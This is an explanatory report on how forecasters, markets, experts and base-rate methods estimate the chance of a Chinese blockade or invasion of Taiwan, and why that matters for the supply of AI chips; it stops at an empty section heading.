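# Estimating the probability of a Taiwan blockade and other geopolitical shocks to AI computing power

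## Why the chance of a Taiwan crisis matters for AI, and how a probability is judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are trained and run on specialised chips. Most of the advanced ones come from Taiwan, a self-governing island that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory and has never ruled out taking by force. A war or blockade there would cut off most of the new supply of computing power for AI, known as compute. Researchers, professional forecasters and traders on prediction markets have therefore tried to estimate the probability of such an event within a given period. Their estimates differ widely, and they are hard to check because such events are rare and the outcomes of forecasts for the 2030s are not yet known.

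### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 consists of several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply the data. A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins them. The leading version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) process that places the die and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, describes CoWoS as a critical chokepoint because conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. Epoch AI estimates that a factory makes the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging follows about eight weeks after the die is made.

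TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Published figures for its market share vary because they describe different markets. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives its share of foundry business for chips of all generations. AI chips need the newest generations, which the industry labels in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. Current AI chips use processes from 5 nm down to 3 nm, and Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of world production in that range at about 90%. The German broadcaster DW gives over 90% for the most advanced chips used in AI. All these figures include TSMC's plants abroad, so measuring dependence on Taiwan requires subtracting those plants' output.

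Production is also physically concentrated. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, most AI chips were made using versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably ran in only two or three plants.

Packaging was the tighter constraint in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity that year but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones, laptops and other products took the rest of the dies, so a foundry short of AI dies could in principle have diverted capacity from those products. That reserve is shrinking. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder.

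The other links in the chain lie outside Taiwan, and some are just as concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured their concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, the square of one firm's 90% share. HBM, made by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, scores 4,174. Leading-edge lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, scores the full 10,000. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that do this with extreme ultraviolet light (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Anyone replacing lost Taiwanese plants would first need machines from ASML.

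A component's share of spending is a poor guide to how much its loss would matter. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components by the end of 2025, while packaging made up 15% and logic dies about 14%. TSMC dominates packaging and logic dies, which together account for less than a third of spending. Akimitsu argues that a price rise in such an input barely changes the cost of the final product, and that the danger is losing the input altogether. Even paying triple for packaging would not help if the only large supplier had stopped shipping.

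TSMC is building plants abroad, most of all in Phoenix, Arizona, where it plans to invest $265 billion. Its first plant there has produced 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the City of Phoenix says the proportion of working chips is comparable to Taiwan's. Nvidia's current AI chips use processes of the same class. But TSMC only began early construction of a packaging plant in Arizona in 2026, so AI dies made in Phoenix still have to be packaged elsewhere, mainly in Taiwan, before they can be used.

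More capacity will come slowly. Zhang Yaqi's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese news report with a transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, says the second Phoenix plant is due to start 3 nm production in the third quarter of 2027 and a Japanese one in 2028. TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona plant on December 4, 2026 but gave no production date. Over the next several years, it intends to build 13 advanced plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas, so expansion abroad will not soon end the dependence on Taiwan. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new process, building the capacity and bringing it to full output now takes five to seven years.

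If a crisis cut off supply from TSMC, its rivals could replace part of it. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC's customers, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those products were laptop and phone processors, and a small phone die is much easier to make in quantity than a large AI accelerator. China's domestic industry also makes some notable AI chips.

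### Kinds of crisis

Several different events could interrupt this supply, and forecasts about Taiwan often concern only one of them.

A blockade is the use or threat of military force to stop ships and aircraft from reaching a territory. A blockade of Taiwan could halt chip production there without damaging any factories, because they rely on imports. Japan is a leading source of their wafers and chemicals (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026), and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel.

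A quarantine is more limited than a blockade and controls traffic through law enforcement. For example, China's coast guard might order ships bound for Taiwanese ports to undergo customs inspection. Most cargo could still get through, and China could present the measure as routine policing.

An invasion is the landing of armed forces to seize territory. An outlying island would count under some definitions and not under others.

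In a military exercise, forces practise operations, sometimes with live fire that closes stretches of sea and air for a few days. Exercises near Taiwan are frequent. The online forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that they could let China move rapidly to a full blockade. On the first day, an observer might be unable to tell whether an exercise or a blockade had begun.

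In 1962 President Kennedy called the American naval cordon around Cuba a quarantine, although warships enforced it. An analyst would count it as a blockade when sorting past cases by the force involved, but not when sorting them by official label. Whoever writes a forecasting question therefore has to specify in advance which acts count, how long they must last and whose report decides.

Other shocks could disrupt the same supply chain. A war in Korea would threaten SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the world's HBM. A cut in energy supplies could stop factories even without an attack. Materials are another weak point. The metal gallium, for example, comes almost entirely from China, and Akimitsu's index for it is close to 9,800. This report uses Taiwan as its main example because so much of the supply chain depends on it and because forecasters have given it the most attention, but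 the methods for estimating its risk also apply to the other shocks.

### Why AI forecasts need the number

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. Many timelines extrapolate from the growth of compute, which assumes that new chips keep arriving. A Taiwan crisis would break that assumption, and estimates of the resulting delay range from months to many years.

The probability of a crisis is a weight in such a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some AI milestone by 2035 if Taiwan's chips keep flowing, and 40% if a crisis stops them. Each figure is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event assuming another happens. With a 20% chance of a crisis, the overall probability is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. A forecaster who publishes the 60% without mentioning Taiwan is in effect assuming that the chance of a crisis is zero.

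*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that this is common practice. Its main example is the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, whose overall forecasts did not mention the possibility of a conflict. When AI scenarios did include a conflict over Taiwan, AI was the cause. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider an invasion or blockade only in response to America's lead in compute. In another scenario, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, after American cyberattacks on its AI programme. Neither scenario included a war that began for older reasons of territory and nationalism. The essay rests on a few prominent examples rather than a survey of the field, and its author disclaims expertise on China. It accepts that forecasters may leave such shocks out of their models, but argues that they should say so and, where the risk is significant,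 estimate it.

How much the omission matters depends on how far away the milestone is. The annual hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. With an illustrative hazard of 2%, the chance of a crisis is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, within three years and 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%, within fifteen. A reader who expects transformative AI before 2030 can therefore treat Taiwan as a minor correction, as the essay concedes, but one who expects it in the late 2030s cannot. A constant hazard is a simplification. Military preparations could raise the risk in particular years, and so could progress in AI, if it changed what Beijing thought it would gain or lose by waiting.

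### Judging a probability

A probability for a single event expresses a degree of belief. Someone who gives a 5% chance to a blockade of Taiwan next year should consider five cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. A blockade would not by itself prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 5% chance do sometimes occur, so judging a forecaster requires many forecasts.

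An estimate usually starts from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a set of comparable past cases. For example, three blockades in 150 years of comparable disputes give a base rate of 2% a year. The set of cases is called the reference class, and choosing it can matter more than counting the events in it. If an analyst decides that 100 of those years were too quiet to be comparable, the same three blockades give 6% a year.

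Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 events and about ten happen, the forecaster is well calibrated. Anyone who knows the base rate can achieve this by giving 10% every time. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A second forecaster might give 50% to twenty of the same events and 0% to the other eighty. If the ten that happen are all among the twenty, this forecaster is just as well calibrated and far more useful.

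The Brier score measures both qualities in one number. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 5% forecast scores 0.05² = 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it does. Over the 100 events above, the first forecaster averages 0.09 and the second 0.05. Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score, so scores from different sources are not always comparable.

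The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a 5% forecast scores −ln 0.95 = 0.05 if the event fails to occur and −ln 0.05 = 3.00 if it occurs. The two scores part company near zero:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
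| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.640 | 0.223 | 1.61 |

If the event happens, the Brier score gives similar penalties to forecasts of 0.1% and 5%. The log score gives the 0.1% forecast a penalty more than twice as large as the 5% forecast's, and its penalty for a forecast of exactly zero is infinite.

Under both scores, forecasters get the best average result by stating what they believe, but for rare events the advantage is small. Someone who believes 5% and reports it can expect a Brier score of 0.0475, while reporting 1% worsens that only to 0.0491. In any year without a blockade, the person who said 1% will have the better score, even if 5% was closer to the truth. Yet over a decade, a 1% annual chance of a crisis adds up to about 10%, and a 5% annual chance to about 40%.

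Analysts can estimate the probability in three ways. They can count past blockades, crises and wars and compute a base rate. They can ask specialists, giving more weight to those who are well calibrated on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon know. Or they can have many forecasters compete, either in a tournament that scores and combines their forecasts or in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event occurs and the price serves as the probability.

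## What has been forecast about Taiwan, and why the numbers disagree

Published probabilities of a Chinese move against Taiwan run from 0% to 100%. In 2022 the American scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro called some use of force within five years a certainty, as von Sydow reports in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (2024), a review of ten years of forecasts. In contrast, 82 people gave a combined forecast of 0% for the next six months when they answered RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site of the American research organisation RAND. The two forecasts could both turn out right, because they cover different periods and RAND's covers only the main island. For example, a missile fired at an outlying island in 2027 would confirm Mastro's forecast without contradicting RAND's.

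### Crowds and markets

RAND repeats its question for each new six-month period. In mid-December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd estimated a 1% chance of an invasion, blockade or attack between 25 November 2025 and 25 May 2026, down from 2% in late November.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, uses fixed end dates instead. By December 2024, 56 people had answered its question *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following*, and their combined forecast was 0.9% before 2025, 30% before 2030 and 50% before 2035. The 0.9% covered only the last days of December, because "before 2025" means before 1 January 2025, and Metaculus settled that part as No on New Year's Day. In January, the forecasts were 40% before 2030 and 60% before 2035. By June 2025, with 90 forecasters, they were 40% and 70%. The ten-point rise in both forecasts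 within weeks between December and January suggests that the figures are not precise.

The crowd gives lower odds to an invasion. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a 5% chance before 2026, 20% before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a contract that settles the same way as the Metaculus question, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* In April 2026 it had about 1,000 traders and a price of 35%. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites Manifold prices of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, and says the 22% is perhaps a bit high.

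Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025) reports prices from Polymarket, where traders stake cryptocurrency. The price for a blockade by June 2026 peaked at 24% on 18 October 2025, then fell to 17% in late November and 10% on 30 December, when Chinese forces were holding live-fire drills around the island. The price for an invasion by the end of 2026 was 12%. Orrery, a site that republishes Polymarket data, has later prices. Its page *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* shows 13% on 29 July 2026, after $2.3 million of trading. Another page, *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?*, shows 9% on 30 May 2026 for a blockade by the end of the year, but that price deserves little weight because traders had exchanged only $536.60 on the contract since it opened.

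### Experts and officials

In most surveys, specialists give verbal ratings such as "likely" rather than numerical probabilities. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, polled 64 China experts in 2022. According to von Sydow's summary, 9% of them believed China would seek to unify with Taiwan by coercion or military force by 2027. Over ten years, 52% rated force short of invasion "likely" or "very likely", while 8% gave an invasion one of those ratings.

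In a 2023 survey of 354 international relations scholars, the median respondent put the chance that China would use force against Taiwan within a year at 10–19%, yet only 6% of respondents thought that it would. These results are compatible, because if every scholar had given a 15% chance, none of them would have expected China to use force. Analysts cannot convert between the share of experts who expect an event and its probability without knowing how confident each expert is.

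CSIS ran another survey in late 2023, with 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts. This time Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) separated quarantine, blockade and invasion, and asked how likely each was over five years, depending on Beijing's goal. If Beijing wanted to punish Taiwan without forcing unification at once, the experts thought a quarantine was most likely. The Americans leaned towards a quarantine of outlying islands such as Kinmen and Matsu (65% called it likely), while the Taiwanese leaned towards a quarantine of the main island (71%). If Beijing wanted immediate unification, about 80% of both groups expected a blockade with heavy use of weapons.

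These forecasts are conditional on Beijing adopting the goal of forced unification, and they don't give the probability that it will. For example, if the chance of Beijing trying to force unification within five years is 5%, and "likely" means 80%, this path contributes 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% to the probability of a blockade. If the chance is 30%, which is also consistent with the survey, it contributes 24%.

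Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours restraint in American foreign policy, emailed 162 specialists in early 2025 and received 51 replies. About 85% of respondents called an invasion within five years unlikely or very unlikely, and none called it very likely (*Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?*, 2025).

Senior officers and former officials have often sounded more alarmed than scholars. Admiral Phil Davidson warned in 2021 of an invasion attempt within six years. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, gave a two-year timeline in 2021 and again in 2023. General Mike Minihan had a "gut" feeling that America would be at war with China in 2025. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, put the chance of an invasion within ten years at more than 50%. Kavanagh argues that commanders have a motive to inflate the threat, because they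 need money from Congress and readiness from their troops. That is a reason to discount their warnings, but it does not show that the scholars are right.

American officials have since become less worried about the near term. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites current and former officials who called an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Xi Jinping had told his forces to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign had delayed their preparations and left the Central Military Commission, which commands them, with two active members out of seven. Beijing also wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. If the governing Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term, one official said, "I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty". The officials spoke anonymously, gave no probabilities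 and discussed an invasion rather than a blockade.

*Where There Is No Will, There Is No Way* (2026), published in March by the Estonian think tank ICDS, had gone further, forecasting that China would not attack in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps not in 2029. The forecast rests partly on the hope that Taiwan's opposition leader, who favours closer ties with the mainland, wins the 2028 election. The paper concedes that she had not yet secured her party's nomination.

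### Converting the estimates to annual hazards

Probabilities for different periods become easier to compare as annual hazards. Let P be the probability of the event within T years and h the annual hazard, held constant for simplicity. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, so the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. That must equal 1 − P. Taking the T-th root and rearranging gives

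h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

RAND's 1% covers half a year, so 1/T is 2. The chance of no event in a full year is 0.99² = 0.980, which gives an annual hazard of 2.0%. Metaculus's 40% covers the four and a half years from June 2025 to the start of 2030, so the chance of no event in a year is 0.60^(1/4.5) = 0.893, and the annual hazard is 10.7%.

| Source and date | Forecasters or money traded | Event | Years | Probability | Annual hazard |
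|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, Nov 2024 | 82 | Invasion, blockade or attack on main island | 0.5 | 0% | under 1% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, Dec 2025 | – | Same | 0.5 | 1% | 2.0% |
| Metaculus, Dec 2024 | 56 | Full-scale blockade | 5 | 30% | 6.9% |
| Metaculus, Dec 2024 | 56 | Same | 10 | 50% | 6.7% |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | 90 | Same | 4.5 | 40% | 10.7% |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | 90 | Same | 9.5 | 70% | 11.9% |
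| Polymarket via Benzinga, Dec 2025 | – | Blockade | 0.5 | 10% | 19% |
| Polymarket via Orrery, May 2026 | $537 | Blockade of main island | 0.6 | 9% | 15% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | – | Full-scale invasion | 2.5 | 20% | 8.5% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | – | Same | 4.5 | 30% | 7.6% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | – | Same | 9.5 | 41% | 5.4% |
| Manifold, Apr 2026 | about 1,000 | Same | 3.7 | 35% | 11% |
| Polymarket via Benzinga, Dec 2025 | over $2 million | Invasion | 1 | 12% | 12% |
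| Polymarket via Orrery, July 2026 | $2.3 million | Offensive to take any inhabited territory | 1.4 | 13% | 9.3% |
| Scholars via von Sydow, 2023 | 354 | Use of force | 1 | 10–19% | 10–19% |

Converting a forecast to an annual hazard magnifies rounding when the forecast covers a short period. RAND displays whole percentages, so its 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which makes the annual hazard anything from 1% to 3%. With two weeks left in 2024, Metaculus's 0.9% would have converted to an implausible annual hazard of 21%, probably because few forecasters had lowered their old numbers as the deadline approached.

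The surveys that used only words are missing from the table because they give no value for P. If "unlikely" covers anything from 5% to 40%, then an "unlikely" invasion within five years has an annual hazard of about 1% to 10%, and almost every invasion estimate in the table falls in or near that range. Kavanagh's respondents and the Metaculus crowd may therefore hold the same view. Asia Society's *The Stakes* is hard to compare with other forecasts for the same reason, since it calls forceful unification "unlikely" in 2026.

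### Where the disagreement comes from

RAND's 1% covers half a year and Metaculus's 50% covers ten years, which accounts for much of the apparent gap between them. A 1% chance in every half-year gives a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, chance over a decade, which is still far below 50%.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different events. Metaculus forecasters give a blockade before 2035 a much higher chance than an invasion, and von Sydow found that scenario writers also ranked a blockade as more likely. The scholars' "use of force" is broader than either, since it could include a strike on a ship. But differences in definition don't explain RAND's figures, which are the lowest in the table even though its question should have a higher probability than one about a blockade alone, because it includes an invasion, a blockade and any armed attack that hits the main island.

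A belief that the danger will rise could explain part of the remaining gap. Someone who expects a hazard of 1% in 2027 and 5% in each of the following four years has a five-year probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.95⁴, or 19%. The formula converts this to an average annual hazard of 4.2%, about four times their estimate for 2027. The officials in the Reuters report expect a similar pattern, with little risk before 2028 and more afterwards.

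The Metaculus invasion forecasts show the opposite pattern, with the hazard falling from about 8% a year in 2026 and 2027 to 6.5% in 2028 and 2029 and 3.4% from 2030 to 2034. The 6.5% figure is 1 − √(0.70/0.80), because the chance of no invasion so far falls from 80% at the start of 2028 to 70% at the start of 2030. A falling hazard can be reasonable, since a forecaster who is unsure whether Beijing means to invade should treat each year without an invasion as some evidence that it does not. For a blockade, however, the June 2025 figures imply that the hazard rises from 10.7% a year before 2030 to 12.9% afterward. The crowd may believe that China will turn from invasion to blockade, but the same pattern could appear if two separate groups of volunteers answered the questions and never compared their answers.

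Rising risk can reconcile RAND's estimate with Metaculus's only if the rise is very steep. If the hazard stays at RAND's 2% a year until the end of 2027, it would have to jump to about 21% a year in 2028 and 2029 to reach Metaculus's 40% chance of a blockade before 2030. Some people may believe that, but none of the officials or analysts above has proposed so steep a rise.

The remaining disagreement is real, and the clearest case comes from the end of 2025. RAND's forecasters gave 1% to any invasion, blockade or attack over about six months, while Polymarket's traders gave 10% to a blockade alone over nearly the same months. Differences in definition can't explain that gap, although the way small markets form prices may account for some of it. No blockade came, but that only weakly supports RAND's forecast. Its forecasters had given 99% to that outcome and the traders 90%, so the result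 favours RAND by a factor of just 1.1.

*Strait war risk exaggerated* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that Michael DeSombre, a senior American diplomat, said markets overestimate the chance of a conflict by 2027 because deterrence is strong and Xi is a rational actor. His job includes reassuring allies and investors, so he has a reason to say this, just as a general has a reason to warn of war. Estimates also differ with the experts' nationality. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, 51% of the Taiwanese experts thought a distant blockade was likely if Beijing wanted to punish the island, compared with 23% of the American experts. Both groups read the same question, with the same definition and five-year period, so wording cannot explain the difference.

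The forecasts disagree partly because they lack systematic methods. Von Sydow found no public study that used a formal statistical model to quantify the risk, and none of the forecasts in the review started from a base rate. Most relied on China's military capabilities and political attitudes, and gave little attention to its economic and diplomatic reasons for restraint.

### How wording decides the outcome

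Forecasters on these sites predict how a question will be settled, which is close to, but not the same as, predicting the event. Polymarket's blockade contract shows how much the rules can exclude. For the contract to resolve yes, China must stop normal foreign commercial traffic to or from the main island's chief ports or airports, by force or the threat of it, for at least 24 hours. Exercises do not count unless they actively stop foreign ships or aircraft. Customs delays, the seizure of a single ship, and shipping companies' decisions to stay away without Chinese enforcement do not count either. A broad consensus of credible reporting settles the question, and if that is ambiguous, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer.

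A quarantine that let most cargo through would therefore probably resolve as No. RAND's definition, which requires China to cut Taiwan off from the rest of the world, would probably also exclude it. But the experts in the CSIS survey thought a quarantine was the most likely form of coercion, so the questions behind the best-known forecasts may not cover the most likely crisis.

The invasion contracts have the opposite problem. Polymarket's resolves Yes if China launches an offensive to seize any inhabited island under Taiwan's administration. Capturing Kinmen, a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, would therefore count even if every chip factory kept running. The same operation would not count under RAND's wording. One Manifold contract on an invasion before 2027 explicitly excludes blockades, so a blockade that stopped all of Taiwan's exports would not make it resolve Yes.

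China's live-fire exercises around Taiwan on 29 and 30 December 2025 tested such rules. Manifold's *China blockades Taiwan in 2025?* required Chinese forces to physically prevent ships from reaching any of five named ports. It also required a listed source, such as Reuters or Taiwan's defence ministry, to confirm a "blockade". An exercise would count if it met both conditions. China closed several zones to ships and aircraft, some within 12 nautical miles of the coast. The drills affected 11 of Taipei's 14 flight routes, and about 6,000 passengers could not travel to Kinmen and Matsu, but airlines cancelled no international flights.

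Some traders began to buy Yes. One argued that the practical effect was a blockade of certain routes and that the ambiguity looked deliberate. Others replied that no ship had tried to enter a closed zone, so China had not physically stopped any, and that news reports described a "simulated" blockade. The market settled as No on 6 January. Polymarket's rules would have led to the same answer more directly, since they exclude drills that do not stop traffic.

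One trader who bought Yes agreed that the exercise was not a blockade, but thought the chance of being wrong about the settlement was much higher than the 2% at which the betting had started. Doubt about settlement can badly distort prices for rare events. If the true chance of a blockade is 1%, and there is a further 1% chance that a judge will mistake a drill for one, the fair price is almost 2%, and about half of that comes from the risk of a mistaken ruling.

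Precise thresholds do not remove the problem. An early draft of the Manifold rules required traffic to fall by at least 50% against the previous 30 days, at three or more ports, with interference within 50 nautical miles. Traders asked who would measure this and what would happen at 51 miles. The market's creator dropped the thresholds, fearing that the market could settle as No on a technicality despite a real blockade, for instance because it lasted 23 hours. Another trader feared the opposite, that someone would call a single intercepted ship a blockade. Requiring a respected newspaper to use the word "blockade" addresses both worries, but the result then depends on editors' choice of words, and governments would press them on it in a crisis.

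People who agree on what happened may still disagree about whether it happened before a contract's deadline. Bloomberg reported in *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) that Polymarket held back payment on a contract with more than $115 million of bets on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February, while traders argued over the timeline of the attack. A blockade that began around midnight on 31 December could cause the same dispute.

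### A question about lost chip shipments

Someone who wants to know about the supply of compute cares about ships and soldiers only because they could stop chips from leaving Taiwan. A question can ask about the chips directly:

> *In any three consecutive calendar months ending before 1 January 2030, will the value of Taiwan's exports of integrated circuits and computers fall below half its monthly average for the preceding twelve months? And will a panel of three judges, appointed in advance, find that Chinese force, threats of force or controls on traffic were the main cause? If Taiwan stops publishing its figures, the panel will use the import records of its main customers.*

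The wording includes computers because many AI chips leave the island inside finished servers, which customs officers record under a different heading.

Such a question covers an invasion, a blockade and a quarantine together, so forecasters don't have to guess which one Beijing would choose or what journalists would call it. The drills of December 2025 would clearly count as No, and so would the seizure of Kinmen, unless it scared off shipping. If airlines and shipping companies refused to serve Taiwan after a Chinese warning, Polymarket's contract could settle as No because China had enforced nothing, but this question would settle as Yes because the chips would be just as unavailable. If a naval blockade left the airports open, exports might continue until the factories ran short of fuel or chemicals, because chips are light and valuable enough to go by air. A question about ships would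 settle as Yes within a day of such a blockade, but this one would do so only if the shortage came.

Forecasters have less history to draw on when the question is about lost chip exports rather than a blockade. They can count past blockades, but China has never halved Taiwan's chip exports for three months, so they have to estimate the chance of each kind of crisis and then its effect on trade. Few people are experts in both Beijing's intentions and the logistics of chipmaking.

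Another difficulty is that an earthquake, a collapse in demand or a new American export rule could also halve the figure, so judges must decide what caused the drop. This brings back some of the discretion that the trade figures were meant to remove. Without the clause on causes, the question would be easier to settle and would measure the risk to chip supply from every source, but we would no longer learn much about China from it.

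The three-month rule excludes brief disruptions but delays the answer, and a blockade that began in November 2029 would come too late to count. The 50% threshold is as arbitrary as the one Manifold's traders rejected. Asking the same question at 25%, 50% and 90% would make the choice of threshold matter less and show how severe a loss forecasters expect, but each forecaster would have to give three times as many answers.

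## Base rates: estimating the risk from past blockades, crises and wars

To estimate a risk from base rates, an analyst chooses a reference class, counts the events in it and the years in which they could have happened, turns the count into a rate, and adjusts the rate for whatever has changed since. The British online magazine UnHerd described six anonymous superforecasters (people selected as the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) who worked this way. They estimated the chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2026, about five years ahead. They first noted that China had not invaded Taiwan in the 70 years since 1949. If the chance had been 50% in every five-year period, the probability of fourteen periods in a row without an invasion would have been 0.5¹⁴, or about one in 16,000, so the chance had to be below 50%. Then they weighed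 China's growing strength and Taiwan's poor defences against the risk that a war would pose to any Chinese leader. Their estimates ranged from 8% to 23%, with a median of 14%.

The superforecasters were asked about a conflict with 100 deaths, but they started from the record of invasions. Fighting in the Taiwan Strait has killed more than 100 people several times since 1949, so the first step requires a closer look at the history.

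### The record in the Taiwan Strait

The Chinese civil war left the defeated Nationalist government in control of Taiwan and several small islands close to the mainland, including Kinmen and Matsu. In October 1949 about 9,000 Communist troops landed on Kinmen, where the garrison defeated them within three days. China was preparing to invade Taiwan itself when the Korean War began in June 1950 and President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait.

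Taiwan imposed the first blockade in its conflict with mainland China. In 1949 the Nationalists declared the mainland's ports closed, and for years their navy intercepted merchant ships bound for those ports.

China began shelling Kinmen in September 1954. In January 1955 it captured the Yijiangshan Islands, farther north, and the Nationalists then abandoned the nearby Dachen Islands. On 23 August 1958 China began a much heavier bombardment of Kinmen. Artillery and torpedo boats kept most supplies from the island for about two weeks, until American warships began escorting convoys to within three miles of the shore. Beijing suspended the bombardment in October, then shelled the island on alternate days until 1979. A naval battle in 1965 was the last clash between the two sides to kill more than 100 people.

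In 1995 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan after the island's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States. In March 1996, before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, China fired more missiles, this time into zones close to the ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, China fired missiles over the island and held drills on all sides of it. China has held several more large drills since then, including in December 2025.

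China did not blockade the main island in any of these episodes. It did blockade Kinmen in 1958.

### From a count to a rate

There was no blockade of Taiwan's main island in the 76 years from the start of 1950 to the end of 2025. The obvious estimate of the annual probability is k/n, where k is the number of events and n is the number of years at risk. Here that is zero, which would mean that a blockade is impossible. Two standard formulas give estimates above zero.

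Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every annual probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before anyone looks at the record. It then weights each probability by how well it fits the record and takes the average:

annual probability = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a blockade and one without. For Taiwan it gives 1/78, or 1.3% a year.

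The gamma-Poisson estimate starts from a rate, λ, at which events arrive independently of one another. The analyst describes the initial uncertainty about λ by a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers with two settings, a and b. After k events in n years the curve is still a gamma distribution, with settings a + k and b + n, and its average is (a + k)/(b + n). So a works like a number of imaginary events and b like a number of imaginary years. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a starting point that gives consistent answers whether one works with the rate or with the average wait between events. It sets a to 0.5 and b to 0:

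annual rate = (k + 0.5)/n

For Taiwan this is 0.5/76, or 0.7% a year.

One estimate is twice the other, although both use the same record, because with no events to count, the result depends heavily on the assumption made beforehand. The uncertainty within each method is larger than the difference between the two estimates. Under the Jeffreys estimate, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 0.003% and 2.5% a year.

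Over five years, the risk comes to 3.2% for Jeffreys and 6.2% for Laplace.

The absence of a blockade since 1950 helps us rule out high rates more than it helps us distinguish between low ones. If the annual risk had been 3.9% throughout, there would have been a 5% chance of 76 years without a blockade. At 10.7%, the annual risk implied by Metaculus's mid-2025 forecast for the years before 2030, the chance would have been about one in 5,400. Anyone who accepts that forecast must therefore believe the risk is now much higher than its average since 1950.

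The same formulas provide a check on the superforecasters' starting point. Between 1950 and 2020, at least three episodes each killed 100 or more people: the fighting of 1954–55, the bombardment of 1958 and the battle of 1965. The Jeffreys formula gives 3.5/71, or 4.9% a year and 22% over five years. Including raids on the islands in the early 1950s would raise this estimate. But an analyst who starts counting in 1966, reasoning that the civil war had died down by then, finds no events in 55 years and a five-year risk of 4.5%. The superforecasters' median of 14% lies between these two estimates.

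### How far the choice of class moves the answer

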